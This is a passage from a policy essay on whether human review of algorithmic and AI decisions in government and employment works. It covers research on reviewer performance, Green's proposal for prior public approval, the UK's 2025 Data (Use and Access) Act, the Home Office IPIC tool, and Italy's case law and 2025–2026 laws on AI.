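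In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests first and wanted guidance on when to override the system. Bias is hard to catch partly because it is often invisible in a single file. A reviewer who sees one rejected woman can't tell whether the program would have accepted a man with the same record. An analyst can check for this by comparing a thousand decisions.

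A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues helps to reconcile these results. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports its finding that, across more than a hundred studies, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the person and improved it where the AI was not. This fits the arithmetic, because a better program leaves reviewers fewer errors to find and more correct outputs to change wrongly. It also fits the Colorado trial, in which social workers knew things about the family that the program did not.

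### Reviewing the output of a language model

Language models can sort letters, summarise files or mark exams, which gives reviewers far more material to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in psychology and computer science to check the marks that OpenAI's o4-mini had given to students' answers, 41 answers to each of two exercises. The participants had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

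Many tried to check every answer anyway and found it ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer they had learned the model handled badly. The study involved only four groups of three people and examined how they experienced the work, not how many errors they caught. Still, it shows that complete review quickly becomes impossible when nobody has set aside time for it.

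Having the model pass doubtful cases to a person can be a fragile solution, as Yorke (2026) shows in *Beyond accuracy*. Yorke had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable versions of the instructions and settings. The versions were almost equally accurate, scoring between 68.2% and 70.3% against human coders' labels.

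Yorke then applied the same rule to all eight versions, sending an output to a human if the model's score for it was below 0.99. The rule flagged 0.9% of the outputs under one version and 41% under another. About 30% of the labels were wrong, so a rule that flags 0.9% of the outputs can expose at most 3% of the errors, even if the reviewers never make a mistake. An official who read that "staff review uncertain cases" would not know whether staff were reviewing 0.9% of the outputs or 41%.

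Comparing several versions does not solve the problem either. On 191 questions, all eight versions gave the same label and the human coders had chosen a different one, so a reviewer who looked only at disagreements between versions would have missed these questions. Yorke did not test any reviewers, and newer models may well label more accurately. But an agency that uses selective review should also check a random sample of the outputs that its rule does not flag.

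### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed that staff keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Based on evidence like that above, he argues that all of them rely on people to oversee algorithms, which people mostly do badly.

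He sees a contradiction in asking staff to find the mistakes of a program that the agency typically bought because it predicts better than they do. Guidance that treats constant agreement with the program as a sign that decisions are effectively automated can make things worse, because it gives staff a reason to override for show. If a program is right 95% of the time, an arbitrary quota of overrides will mostly replace correct decisions with wrong ones.

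Green's second objection is that oversight rules legitimise programs that should not be in use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. It still let judges consult the score in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green asks what purpose the score serves if it must not affect the sentence. If it does affect sentences, the court's doubts about its quality still have to be resolved.

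The evidence since 2022 supports a weaker version of his first objection. Reviewers catch errors in some settings, as the Allegheny study had already suggested when he wrote. He mentions that study in one sentence and contrasts it with a study in which a program's errors made experts' judgments worse. The Colorado trial is harder to discount because it measured what happened to the children.

His second objection applies however good the reviewers are, because better checking of each file would make it easier for an agency to defend a program with an unjust purpose or an unlawful rule like Robodebt's. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" for the related practice of advertising a "human in the loop" without showing that this person affects the outcome.

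### Who gets the blame

Oversight rules can also determine who takes the blame for errors. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system misidentified him. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. But the department's leaders had chosen to use the system in a largely Black city, although such systems were known to be less accurate for Black faces. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

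The officers deserved criticism. If a system is wrong 96% of the time, an investigator has good reason to look for other evidence before arresting anyone. But the officers were also in Elish's moral crumple zone, and disciplining them does not change the system that the next investigator will use.

Htin, a lawyer, gives an example from outside government in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin does not find the driver's inattention surprising, because people's attention tends to drift when they monitor a machine that usually works.

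Social workers face a similar problem. If a social worker overrides a low score and takes a child from a safe home, or overrides a high score and a child dies, people will ask why she ignored the data. They will also question her judgment if she follows a score that turns out to be biased. She may therefore choose whatever is easiest to defend, which may not be best for the child.

### Approval before use

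Green would keep human review but stop treating it as the main safeguard. He proposes what he calls institutional oversight, in which an agency that wants to use an algorithm for a high-stakes decision would first have to justify doing so in writing and then obtain public approval.

In its justification, the agency must first address whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the technology became. For the rest, the agency must assess how much discretion the decision requires and how reliable the program is. A reliable program could do most of the work on decisions that need little discretion. People should decide without the program if a decision needs a lot of discretion and the program is unreliable. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add a program only if research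 showed that it improved their decisions.

If the plan depends on human oversight, the agency must also show that the oversight works. Green suggests testing it first with ordinary volunteers, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will use the program. After launch, the agency would monitor how staff respond to the program, for example by checking whether their overrides differ by race.

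An elected body or the public would then review the report, and the agency could not start without approval. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology. The council first discusses a published report at a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, he proposes a version of the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and must respond to comments before adopting it.

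This would move the argument to when the people responsible can still change course, and make it harder for them to blame a caseworker later. But approval is a weak check when the information behind it is poor, as Robodebt's passage through Cabinet showed. Publishing the report makes a flaw harder to hide, though officials can still describe the method vaguely.

Prior approval also does not protect people whose circumstances are unusual. A council could properly approve a housing benefit program that is right 95% of the time, and the program would still mistake a courier's loan repayment for income. Someone has to look at his bank statements to catch the error. Green's proposal works better as a condition for relying on human review than as a replacement for it.

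### What a reviewer needs

Defenders of human oversight can reply that most of the failures happened where the reviewer never had a fair chance to catch the error. Sterz and colleagues regard four conditions as necessary and sufficient for effective oversight. Faas and colleagues list them as causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough to recognise a problem), self-control (which an exhausted reviewer may lack) and fitting intentions.

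Allegheny met these conditions better than Poland did. The Allegheny screeners could check the score against the original records and depart from it, although they needed a supervisor's approval to close a "mandatory" case. The Polish clerks could rarely do either in practice. The Joint Research Centre's professionals could reject the advice, but they lacked guidance on when to do so and prioritized their employer's interests.

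The four conditions are hard to disprove as a theory, because anyone can explain a failure afterwards by saying that the reviewer lacked knowledge or motivation. They are more useful before launch, when an agency can check each one. For epistemic access, it should ask what information the reviewer will have that the program lacks. If she has only the same data and less time, the meta-analysis gives little reason to expect an improvement. The caseworker who can telephone the courier has an advantage because she can get information that the program doesn't have.

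Design can help with the other conditions. Htin recommends "friction", meaning steps meant to slow the reviewer down. A judge might have to write down her reasoning before seeing a risk score, and then reconcile the two if they differ. Experiments reviewed by Green found that making a preliminary decision first can improve how people use a program's advice. Htin also recommends showing reviewers when a case is unlike those the program learned from, and training them on its failures as well as its normal operation.

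Agencies should be careful with requirements that make only one choice harder. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval to close a high-scoring case but not to open a low-scoring one. That rule may be sensible if missing an abused child is the worse error, but it also discourages staff from correcting false alarms. Asking reviewers for written reasons whether they agree or disagree with the output would put less pressure on them to accept it.

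Reviewers' motivation depends partly on whether the job is worth doing. Participants in the marking study wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for, to understand the model's strengths and weaknesses, to contribute something of their own and to talk to other reviewers. The Colorado teams did discuss each family together. The program reduced disparities more in larger teams, although the trial did not assign team sizes at random.

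Deciding before seeing the recommendation probably protects a caseworker's judgment best, but it takes as long as doing the job without the program. The housing office could use this method for a random 30 of its 300 weekly claims, which would take ten hours a week. When the caseworker and the program disagreed, a senior colleague would investigate which decision was right. In a year the office would cover about 1,500 claims, enough for a reasonable estimate of how often the program errs, and newer staff would get regular practice in judging files without seeing a score.

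## The United Kingdom: more automated decisions, with safeguards afterwards

If reviewers miss many of a program's errors and add some of their own, a government might let the program decide and have staff review only the decisions people dispute. British law moved in that direction on 5 February 2026, when it began allowing organisations to make most important decisions about people without human involvement, as long as the person affected can challenge the result afterwards.

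### The case for automating routine decisions

In March 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said that nobody should spend their working time on a task that digital tools or AI could do better, faster and to the same standard. *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI*, a press release from Open Rights Group, reports the government's claim that AI in the public sector could help save between £45 billion and £87 billion a year. The group, a digital rights organisation, doubts the figure. The Department for Work and Pensions expects the algorithms that look for fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to save £1.6 billion by 2030–31, according to *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment by the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

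The government's case also rests on speed and consistency. A claimant who plainly qualifies for help gains nothing by waiting three weeks for an officer to confirm it, and two officers may apply the same rule differently. The previous law restricted decisions that software made alone, which gave organisations a reason to add a person to the process, and some of those people probably did little more than sign off on the software's decision. An office that openly lets software decide must at least tell people so and give them a way to object.

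Even so, 91% of adults in a survey cited by the ICO had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

### From a prohibition to a right of challenge

After Brexit the UK kept its own copy of the EU's Article 22, with the same three exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D. A public body can now let software make decisions on the same legal basis it uses for much of its ordinary work, which is that it needs the data for a task in the public interest. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* points out that the change is not retroactive, so it does not legalise decisions made before February 2026.

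In return, an organisation that makes a significant decision by software alone must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The test for a significant decision is essentially the same as in the EU's Article 22.

A restriction remains for "special category" data, which includes information about health, ethnic origin, religion and trade union membership. If a decision relies even partly on such data, software may make it alone in only two situations. The first is when the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. The second is when there is a substantial public interest in using the special category data, and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

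The police have separate rules. A force can withhold the four safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. An officer must do this without being asked, though the person affected may never hear of it. Someone refused a benefit gets human intervention only on request, and the article that grants this right does not say the intervention must be meaningful. The intelligence services have the weakest test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision does not count as entirely automated if a human had that opportunity but never used it.

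With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations on whether a particular kind of check counts as meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to rule out ten-second approvals or to allow them. They can also add safeguards, such as a deadline for human intervention, which the new articles do not set.

### One council decision under both rules

English councils reduce the council tax bills of some people on low incomes. Suppose a London council's program refuses a school cleaner a reduction because her latest payslip shows £1,900 instead of the usual £1,100. The extra £800 is back pay from the previous year.

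The refusal is a significant decision. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, lists the allocation of welfare benefits and housing among decisions with legal effects. Before February 2026, the council would have needed a law authorising automated refusals, for the same reasons as the housing office that refused the courier. Without one, an officer with the authority to change the result would have had to consider her application before the council refused it.

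Shoosmiths describes an Austrian ruling that shows what this involvement might have looked like. The court gave weight to the fact that advisers were trained in independent assessment, routinely examined the program's results and discussed them with the people concerned. An officer who worked like that would have asked the cleaner about the £800. The council would still have been in breach of the law if the officer had merely signed.

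Under the new rule, the program can refuse her application on the evening she submits it. The council must tell her about the automated decision and how to challenge it. If she replies that the £800 was back pay, an officer can look at her earlier payslips and grant the reduction. The refusal stands if she doesn't challenge it, perhaps because she finds the letter confusing or assumes that the computer is right.

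The council saves a lot of staff time. Suppose it receives 300 applications a week, as the housing office does, and reviewing them all carefully would take 100 hours. If the program refuses 60 and a third of the refused applicants object, officers review only 20 files, in less than seven hours. But if 15 of the refusals are wrong, and the people wrongly refused are no more likely than others to object, officers will see only five of the errors. The other ten households will pay tax they do not owe. People with a good case may object more often, so officers would catch more errors, but Robodebt gives little reason to rely on this.

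The rules change again if the cleaner has arthritis and the council's scheme takes disability into account. A decision that relies on her health data falls under the remaining restriction, so the council would need either her explicit consent or both legal authority and a substantial public interest to let the program decide alone. Two applicants with the same income could therefore receive different kinds of review because one of them is ill. Shoosmiths suggests that organisations using such data consider whether meaningful human involvement before the decision is the safest course.

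The cleaner can also object to the council's use of her data for a public task, a right the 2025 Act did not change. The council must then stop unless it has compelling legitimate grounds to continue. Shoosmiths argues that a person answering such an objection must examine at least the purposes and nature of the practice, if not her individual case. It also expects that having to explain the program's logic clearly will discourage some organisations from using the new freedom.

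### What the regulator expects of a reviewer

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which is using software to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act leaves the rest of the definition to the ICO, the courts and any ministerial regulations.

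The ICO published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. A law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, reports that the reviewer must be trained and must make more than a token gesture. Designing the system does not count as involvement in the decisions it later makes. A council could not, for example, claim that the manager who set the income threshold was the human who refused the cleaner.

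According to the ICO's audit expectations in *Human review*, reviewers should have a manageable caseload, relevant qualifications and enough independence to influence senior managers. The organisation should set target accuracy rates and record every override with the reasons for it. The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which auditors give reviewers deliberately misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful. These expectations go well beyond the wording of the Act, and following them would give an organisation good evidence about its reviewers.

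The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the ICO found many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. Yet in a government survey of organisations using AI, 84% said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no human oversight. The two studies covered different organisations, but an employer can also honestly report that someone checks the results when that person sees only the candidates the software has let through.

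Organisations also still have a reason to overstate their reviewers' role. The four safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so a council can avoid offering them by describing its officers as meaningfully involved. This incentive is weaker than before, when the same description could determine whether the council was allowed to use the program.

For now, organisations have to apply the test without final guidance. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising dated 13 November, still listed the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is supposed to follow.

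### An immigration tool and its "accept" button

The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what its staff should do about people who may have to leave the country. The department describes it as a rules-based tool for prioritising work and maintains that an official considers every recommendation. In November 2024 the Guardian reported on manuals and impact assessments that campaigners had obtained under freedom of information law. These documents showed what considering a recommendation involved.

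Officials could accept a recommendation with a click and no reason, but to reject one they had to write an explanation and tick boxes to classify it. If a rejection takes three minutes longer than an acceptance, an official who doubts ten recommendations in a day needs an extra half-hour to reject them. When a backlog is growing, this strongly encourages officials to agree.

It was reasonable for the Home Office to ask officials to explain why they disagreed with the tool, because their explanations can reveal its faults, and the ICO expects organisations to record them. But asking for explanations only when officials disagree is one-sided, as Allegheny County's approval rule was. Under either system, officials should also give reasons for agreeing, at least in a random sample of cases.

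The manuals show how the Home Office designed the review, but they do not show what officials did in practice. Officials may reject bad recommendations despite the extra work. The department says that a person considers every case, but without the results of a test with planted errors, this assurance only describes the procedure.

The same documents indicated that the Home Office did not specifically tell people that the tool had processed their cases. A migrant who was not told cannot easily argue that the official only clicked "accept". The 2025 Act does little to help, because the duty to give information about a decision applies only if the decision was solely automated, which is what the migrant would need to prove. The tool also used information about health and ethnicity. If a court found that officials were not meaningfully involved, decisions that relied on this information could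 fall under the Act's remaining restriction.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

The government also plans to automate the paperwork civil servants do behind these decisions. In 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, estimated that central government carries out about 143 million complex but repetitive transactions a year, and that 84% of them are highly automatable. Saving one minute on each transaction would free about 1,200 person-years of work annually. The researchers estimated technical potential by judging which tasks AI could help with, but they did not automate the services and count the mistakes.

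From October to December 2024, the government tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts text and summarises documents and meetings, with 20,000 civil servants. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which is almost 6% of a working day of seven hours and 24 minutes. Across the trial, that is equivalent to the working time of about 1,170 full-time staff.

The 26-minute figure is based on participants' own reports, and people are poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its trial of 1,000 licences and found no robust evidence that the time savings had improved productivity, although it had collected little data on the question. Its staff wrote summaries faster with the assistant but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The Department for Work and Pensions compared users with colleagues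 without the assistant and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. The comparison makes this estimate more credible than the 26 minutes, but it still relied on staff's own reports. Today's assistants are much more capable than the 2024 version, so the savings could now be larger.

Even 19 minutes saved a day matters for oversight, because it is almost enough for one more careful review. A benefits office with 20 caseworkers could keep all its staff and use the time to review nearly 100 more files a week, or it could cut a post.

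In March 2025 Rachel Reeves, as chancellor, announced that departments would reduce their administrative costs by 15% by the end of the decade. She expected about 10,000 civil service posts to go and said AI was one reason the government could manage without them. Ministers said the savings would come from back-office functions and protect frontline services.

The unions did not oppose new technology as such. The FDA, which represents senior civil servants, called the distinction between back-office and front-line work artificial and asked ministers to be honest about what the public would lose. Prospect, a union for specialists, warned that a cheaper civil service would not necessarily be a better one. The FDA's point applies to human review, because an officer who checks disputed refusals never meets the public and would look like back-office staff in a budget. But the cleaner's right to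 human intervention can't be exercised unless someone does that job.

The British government openly seeks to transfer duties to software and accepts that this will displace some workers. The Act's rules on automated decisions prevent neither. A public employee who loses a job to software must rely on general employment law and whatever the unions can negotiate.

### Objections from Parliament and campaigners

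The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, began an inquiry into AI in July 2025. Computer Weekly reported that one witness, the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the Act had "decimated" protections against automated decisions. That overstates the change for the cleaner, who still has a right to a human review. But she now has to know about the right and use it, whereas the earlier law put the first duty on the council.

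The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, concludes that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them and cannot get redress when it harms them. The committee also rejects the idea that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop amounts to meaningful involvement. Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026) explains that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick is chief scientific adviser at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport but was writing in a personal capacity. He adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available. An immigration official who knows a recommendation is wrong but has no time to fill in the rejection form would meet the committee's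 standard but not Crick's.

The committee made 20 formal recommendations, which Rijo details in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). A new AI Bill would require prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and organisations would have to disclose and explain their use of AI where it significantly affects people. The Bill would also give effect to the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the UK has signed but not ratified. A single independent regulator would have the power to impose sanctions. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), the announcement accompanying the report, the committee also called for clearer and stronger data protection rules on automated decisions.

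Disclosure would probably do the most for people like the migrant whose case went through IPIC, because they would not first have to prove that the decision was solely automated. Prior approval would address a different weakness. A right to challenge a decision can get the cleaner's refusal corrected, but it does not require anyone to check whether the program treats every one-off payment as regular income.

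Open Rights Group objects more directly to the Act's basic approach. In *AI and the Public Sector*, written for the group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) argues that individual members of the public should not be responsible for recognising and challenging faulty systems. He proposes human rights assessments before a system goes into use, regular audits afterwards and mandatory incident reports. Approval for high-risk systems would expire after a set period, and an agency would need new authorisation to use a system for another purpose. In the council example, an auditor who re-examined a random sample of refusals could find the fault and have the council reopen similar cases, which would help the ten households that never objected.

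Open Rights Group also disputes the financial case. Public bodies have signed about 1,500 AI contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion, and the group warns that errors, legal challenges and the continuing need for human oversight could leave taxpayers worse off. This warning is not a forecast, but Robodebt did cost more than it recovered. A fair estimate of savings would subtract the wages of the people who handle objections and count money wrongly withheld from claimants as a loss to them, not as an efficiency gain.

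The government had until 14 November to answer the committee. On 1 December, the Open Rights Group published *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), in which ten organisations and experts complained to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that no response had appeared. The closest thing to a reply is a letter that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, sent to a different parliamentary committee on 23 September. Narayan (2026) wrote that the safety and security of the British people was the government's overriding priority and that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". His letter does not mention automated decisions about individuals.

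## Italy: from a teacher-placement algorithm to a law on AI and work

Italy was adding limits on automated decisions while Britain was relaxing its rule on them. In 2019, a dispute over where schoolteachers should work led Italy's highest administrative court to set conditions for such decisions. Parliament passed a general law on AI in 2025, and since October 2026 a decree has also restricted what AI may decide about employees.

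### Posts far from home

A 2015 reform known as the "Buona Scuola" (good school) set up a special recruitment plan for state schools, and the education ministry used an algorithm to assign and transfer teachers. Some teachers got posts in provinces far from home, or in a type of school that was not their first choice, and could not find out why.

A program can produce results like these while following its rules exactly. Suppose it fills posts in two rounds. Anna lives in Palermo and has 80 points, enough for the first round. Only three posts are open in Palermo, teachers with more points take them, and the program sends her to Turin. The second round opens 40 more posts in Palermo to teachers who have not been placed, and Bruno, who has 60 points, gets one. The scores and arithmetic are correct, but the order of the rounds, which Anna cannot see, makes the result unfair.

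When teachers sued, the Regional Administrative Court of Lazio objected to using an algorithm at all. In *Italy*, a chapter on how Italian authorities use algorithms, Galetta and D'Ancona report the court's view that an algorithm can never provide the guarantees of Law 241/1990, even if its rules are set in advance. That law governs administrative procedure and gives people the right to take part in procedures that affect them and to receive reasons for the decisions.

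The Council of State, which hears appeals from the regional courts, disagreed in April 2019. It held that software may decide alone in standardised procedures that use data that is certain and verifiable and that leave officials no discretion. It also held that using a computer to sort a large number of applications efficiently was compatible with the constitution's requirement of good administration. But the judges found for the teachers, because nobody could understand how the program had allocated the posts. The Lazio court repeated its objection in September, and in December the Council of State set out its conditions more fully in a second judgment.

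The Council of State had the better argument about the method. An official who worked through the two rounds by hand would also have sent Anna to Turin. But the Lazio court identified a real failure, because the ministry had automated the decision without preparing any reasons to give the people affected.

### The three principles of 2019

The first principle is that the algorithm must be knowable. The authority has to hand over the source code and explain how the program works in terms an ordinary citizen can understand. The Council of State described this as a right to "decipher its logic" and linked it to the ordinary duty to give reasons. Anna could learn from the explanation that there were two rounds, and an expert could check the code to see whether the program ran them as described.

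Second, the decision must not rest on an automated process alone, and an official must be able to check the result and either validate or refute it. This is hard to reconcile with the April judgment, which had allowed software to decide alone where officials had no discretion. One possible solution is that officials could do much of their checking on the program instead of on each file. Galetta and D'Ancona say the authority must verify an algorithm before using it and keep testing and updating it. A ministry that did this might not have to open every teacher's file, but someone would still need the power to change Anna's posting.

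The third principle forbids discrimination. The Council of State took it from the GDPR's preamble, under which organisations should correct inaccurate data, reduce the risk of errors and prevent discriminatory effects. If the program gave no points for part-time teaching and most part-time teachers were women, it would put women at a disadvantage. Nobody would notice this from a single file, as with the biased hiring advice that the Joint Research Centre tested.

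In October 2019 another section of the Council of State upheld the automated marking of answer sheets in competitions for public jobs, without assuming that adding a person always makes a procedure fairer. Such marking involves no judgment and protects candidates' anonymity, and an examiner who could adjust the marks would have been a risk to them.

Italy's data protection authority has asked for more human oversight where software selects people for investigation. The tax agency uses machine learning to look for suspicious patterns. Before it summons a taxpayer the system has selected, qualified staff must carefully assess whether that person's overall position is consistent.

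### A clearer right for companies than for teachers

The three principles entered legislation in 2023, in Article 30 of the Public Contracts Code. A firm bidding for a public contract is entitled to know whether the public body used an automated process and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The decision must include a human contribution "capable of controlling, validating or refuting" the automated result, and the public body must take steps to prevent discrimination. Public bodies must also list on their websites the tools they use for contracts.

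Under the same code, public buyers should evaluate tenders automatically where possible, and they may use AI even where the decision involves discretion, which goes further than the April 2019 judgment. Galetta and D'Ancona suggest that each authority therefore needs a person who can explain the algorithm to competing firms, because an official who can explain a result can also reasonably confirm or reject it. This is a useful test of a reviewer, although someone who understands the program well may still have no time to examine the bids.

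Article 30 protects businesses such as the caterer, so Anna cannot rely on it directly. Some scholars argue that its rules should apply to everyone affected by an automated administrative decision. Until parliament or the courts accept that, Anna's rights rest on the 2019 judgments rather than on a statute.

### The official who remains solely responsible

Law 132/2025 came into force on 10 October 2025 and made Italy the first EU country with a comprehensive national law on AI, according to *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025), a memorandum by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. Article 3 of the law, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), requires AI to respect human autonomy and decision-making power, with human oversight and intervention. But under the same article, the law creates no obligations for AI systems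 beyond those in the EU's AI Act. Article 3 is therefore mainly a guide for interpreting other rules, and most of the AI Act's oversight duties do not apply until December 2027.

Under Article 14, public agencies are to use AI to become more efficient, shorten procedures and provide more and better services. The people concerned must be able to know how the AI works and trace its use. AI may only support the official, who keeps the power to decide and "remains solely responsible" for the measures and procedures in which the agency used it. Agencies must also adopt technical, organisational and training measures so that staff use AI responsibly.

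Galetta and D'Ancona read this as turning the second of the 2019 principles into legislation, but the legislation covers fewer programs than the judgments do. Law 132 uses the AI Act's definition of AI, which excludes software that only carries out rules people have written. If the teachers' program worked that way, it would fall outside Article 14, and Anna would still depend on the case law.

The courier was refused housing benefit after a program wrongly recommended it. Article 14 would provide a named person to answer for that refusal, which is the first requirement of accountability. But it would hold the caseworker "solely" responsible, even though she did not choose the program or decide that she should clear thirty files before lunch. Unless courts also examine her managers' decisions, Article 14 could put her in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

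The last paragraph of Article 14 makes this more likely, because agencies must meet all these requirements with the staff, equipment and money they already have. An agency could still use the hours AI saves for careful review, but the law does not require it to, and Article 14's stated aims are efficiency and speed. The article also sets neither a minimum time nor a method for checking an output. A court could fill part of this gap by asking whether the official was able to validate or refute the result, as the Council of State required in 2019.

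Article 15 sets a firmer rule for courts that use AI. Only the judge may interpret and apply the law, weigh the facts and evidence, and issue rulings. Article 7 similarly leaves decisions about care to doctors. Both articles reserve a function for a profession, as the Illinois nursing bill does for the tasks it lists.

The protection applies only to judges. Article 15 requires the justice ministry to regulate AI that organises court services, simplifies judicial work or handles ancillary administration. These tasks include much of what court clerks do. The article also does not prevent a judge from reading an AI summary of the evidence. If she relies on a summary that omits a witness, she has formally assessed the facts herself, but has considered only those in the summary.

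### What the law promises workers and professionals

Article 11 comes closest to a general statement of the labour principle. Employers are to use AI to improve working conditions, protect workers' physical and mental health, and increase their productivity and the quality of their work. Its use must be safe, reliable and transparent, and must not conflict with human dignity or discriminate. Employers must also tell workers about AI in the cases that an existing employment decree specifies.

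None of this mentions dismissals or transferred duties. Higher productivity is one of the stated aims, and an employer can use it to provide more services or to employ fewer people. A worker whose office used AI to raise output and then cut jobs could argue that this had not improved her working conditions. But a court would have to read the article very broadly to find a right to keep her job, particularly as Article 3 rules out new obligations.

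Article 13 covers the "intellectual professions", such as law and accountancy. Professionals may use AI only for instrumental and supporting activities, and human intellectual work must prevail in the service they provide. They must also tell the client in clear and simple language which AI systems they use.

Article 13 does not specify how to measure whether human work prevails. Suppose a lawyer used to spend ten hours drafting a contract. Now a language model drafts it in a minute and she spends an hour correcting it. Measured in time, almost all the work is human, but the model wrote most of the words. A sensible test might be who made the important choices, such as how to divide the risk between the parties. Under any of these measures, the lawyer could dismiss the two assistants who used to prepare first drafts, because the article covers the service the client receives, not the size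 of the firm.

AI can also hurt professionals' pay, if it cuts a ten-hour job to one hour and clients refuse to pay for ten. In June 2026, the cabinet approved a draft decree that guaranteed fair pay for professional services involving AI, with a scale linked to the AI Act's risk categories. Fotina reports in *Artificial intelligence and work* that the pay increase was optional and depended on the government updating its rules on professional fees within 12 months.

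Article 12 creates an observatory at the labour ministry, chaired by the minister or a representative. Its tasks are to draw up a strategy for AI at work, monitor the effects on the labour market, identify the sectors most affected and promote training for workers and employers. The ministry issued the founding decree on 15 December 2025 (Ministero del Lavoro, 2025). Two days later, it issued a second decree containing guidelines on AI at work and made the observatory responsible for keeping them up to date (Ministero del Lavoro, 2025).

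The observatory could show whether jobs are disappearing without announced dismissals, for instance because public offices no longer replace people who retire. But its members receive no pay or expenses, and it has to work within the ministry's existing budget. Article 12 gives it no power to stop an employer from introducing an AI system.

### What an employer may not leave to AI

Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 mostly sets up the authorities that will enforce the AI Act in Italy, but it also gives employees more specific protection. It came into force on 23 October, according to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*. Its rules on work could apply before the AI Act's high-risk duties because the Act lets member states give workers better protection when employers use AI.

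The central rule in the June draft, as Fotina describes it, voided any decision about an employment relationship, including a dismissal, that rested solely on automated processing by an AI system. Under the decree in force, sanctions based on the unlawful use of AI are also void, according to *Lavoro, nullità per le sanzioni basate sull’uso illegittimo dell’AI*, an article from the employment-law news service NT+ Lavoro. Employers must inform workers about systems that affect decisions, and employees can ask how much AI influenced a decision.

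Suppose a city's bus company uses AI to analyse data from its vehicles, and the system flags a driver for braking too hard when a child ran into the road. If the system suspends him without anyone reviewing the case, that is the kind of decision the rule is meant to cover. Nullity is a stronger remedy for a worker than a fine paid to a regulator, because the employer loses the benefit of the decision. In Italy, a worker whose dismissal is void is normally reinstated with back pay.

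If a manager signs the suspension after ten seconds, Marco has to show that her signature made no real difference. The same problem arises under Article 22 of the GDPR, but his right to ask about the AI's influence should help him. The migrant in Britain whose case an immigration tool had processed was in a weaker position, because the duty to inform people there applies only to solely automated decisions, whereas in Italy it applies to any decision the system affected.

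The company might still give a vague answer, such as "The system provided support," from which Marco would learn nothing. A useful answer would include what the system recommended, whether the manager watched the video or heard Marco's account, and how often managers reject the system's recommendations. If managers had accepted all of the last 200, Marco would have a good reason to ask a court to examine the process.

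The provision in the June draft covered only AI systems, so it would not have applied if the bus company used a simple rule that suspended any driver after three late arrivals. Marco could still rely on Article 22, which applies to any automated processing.

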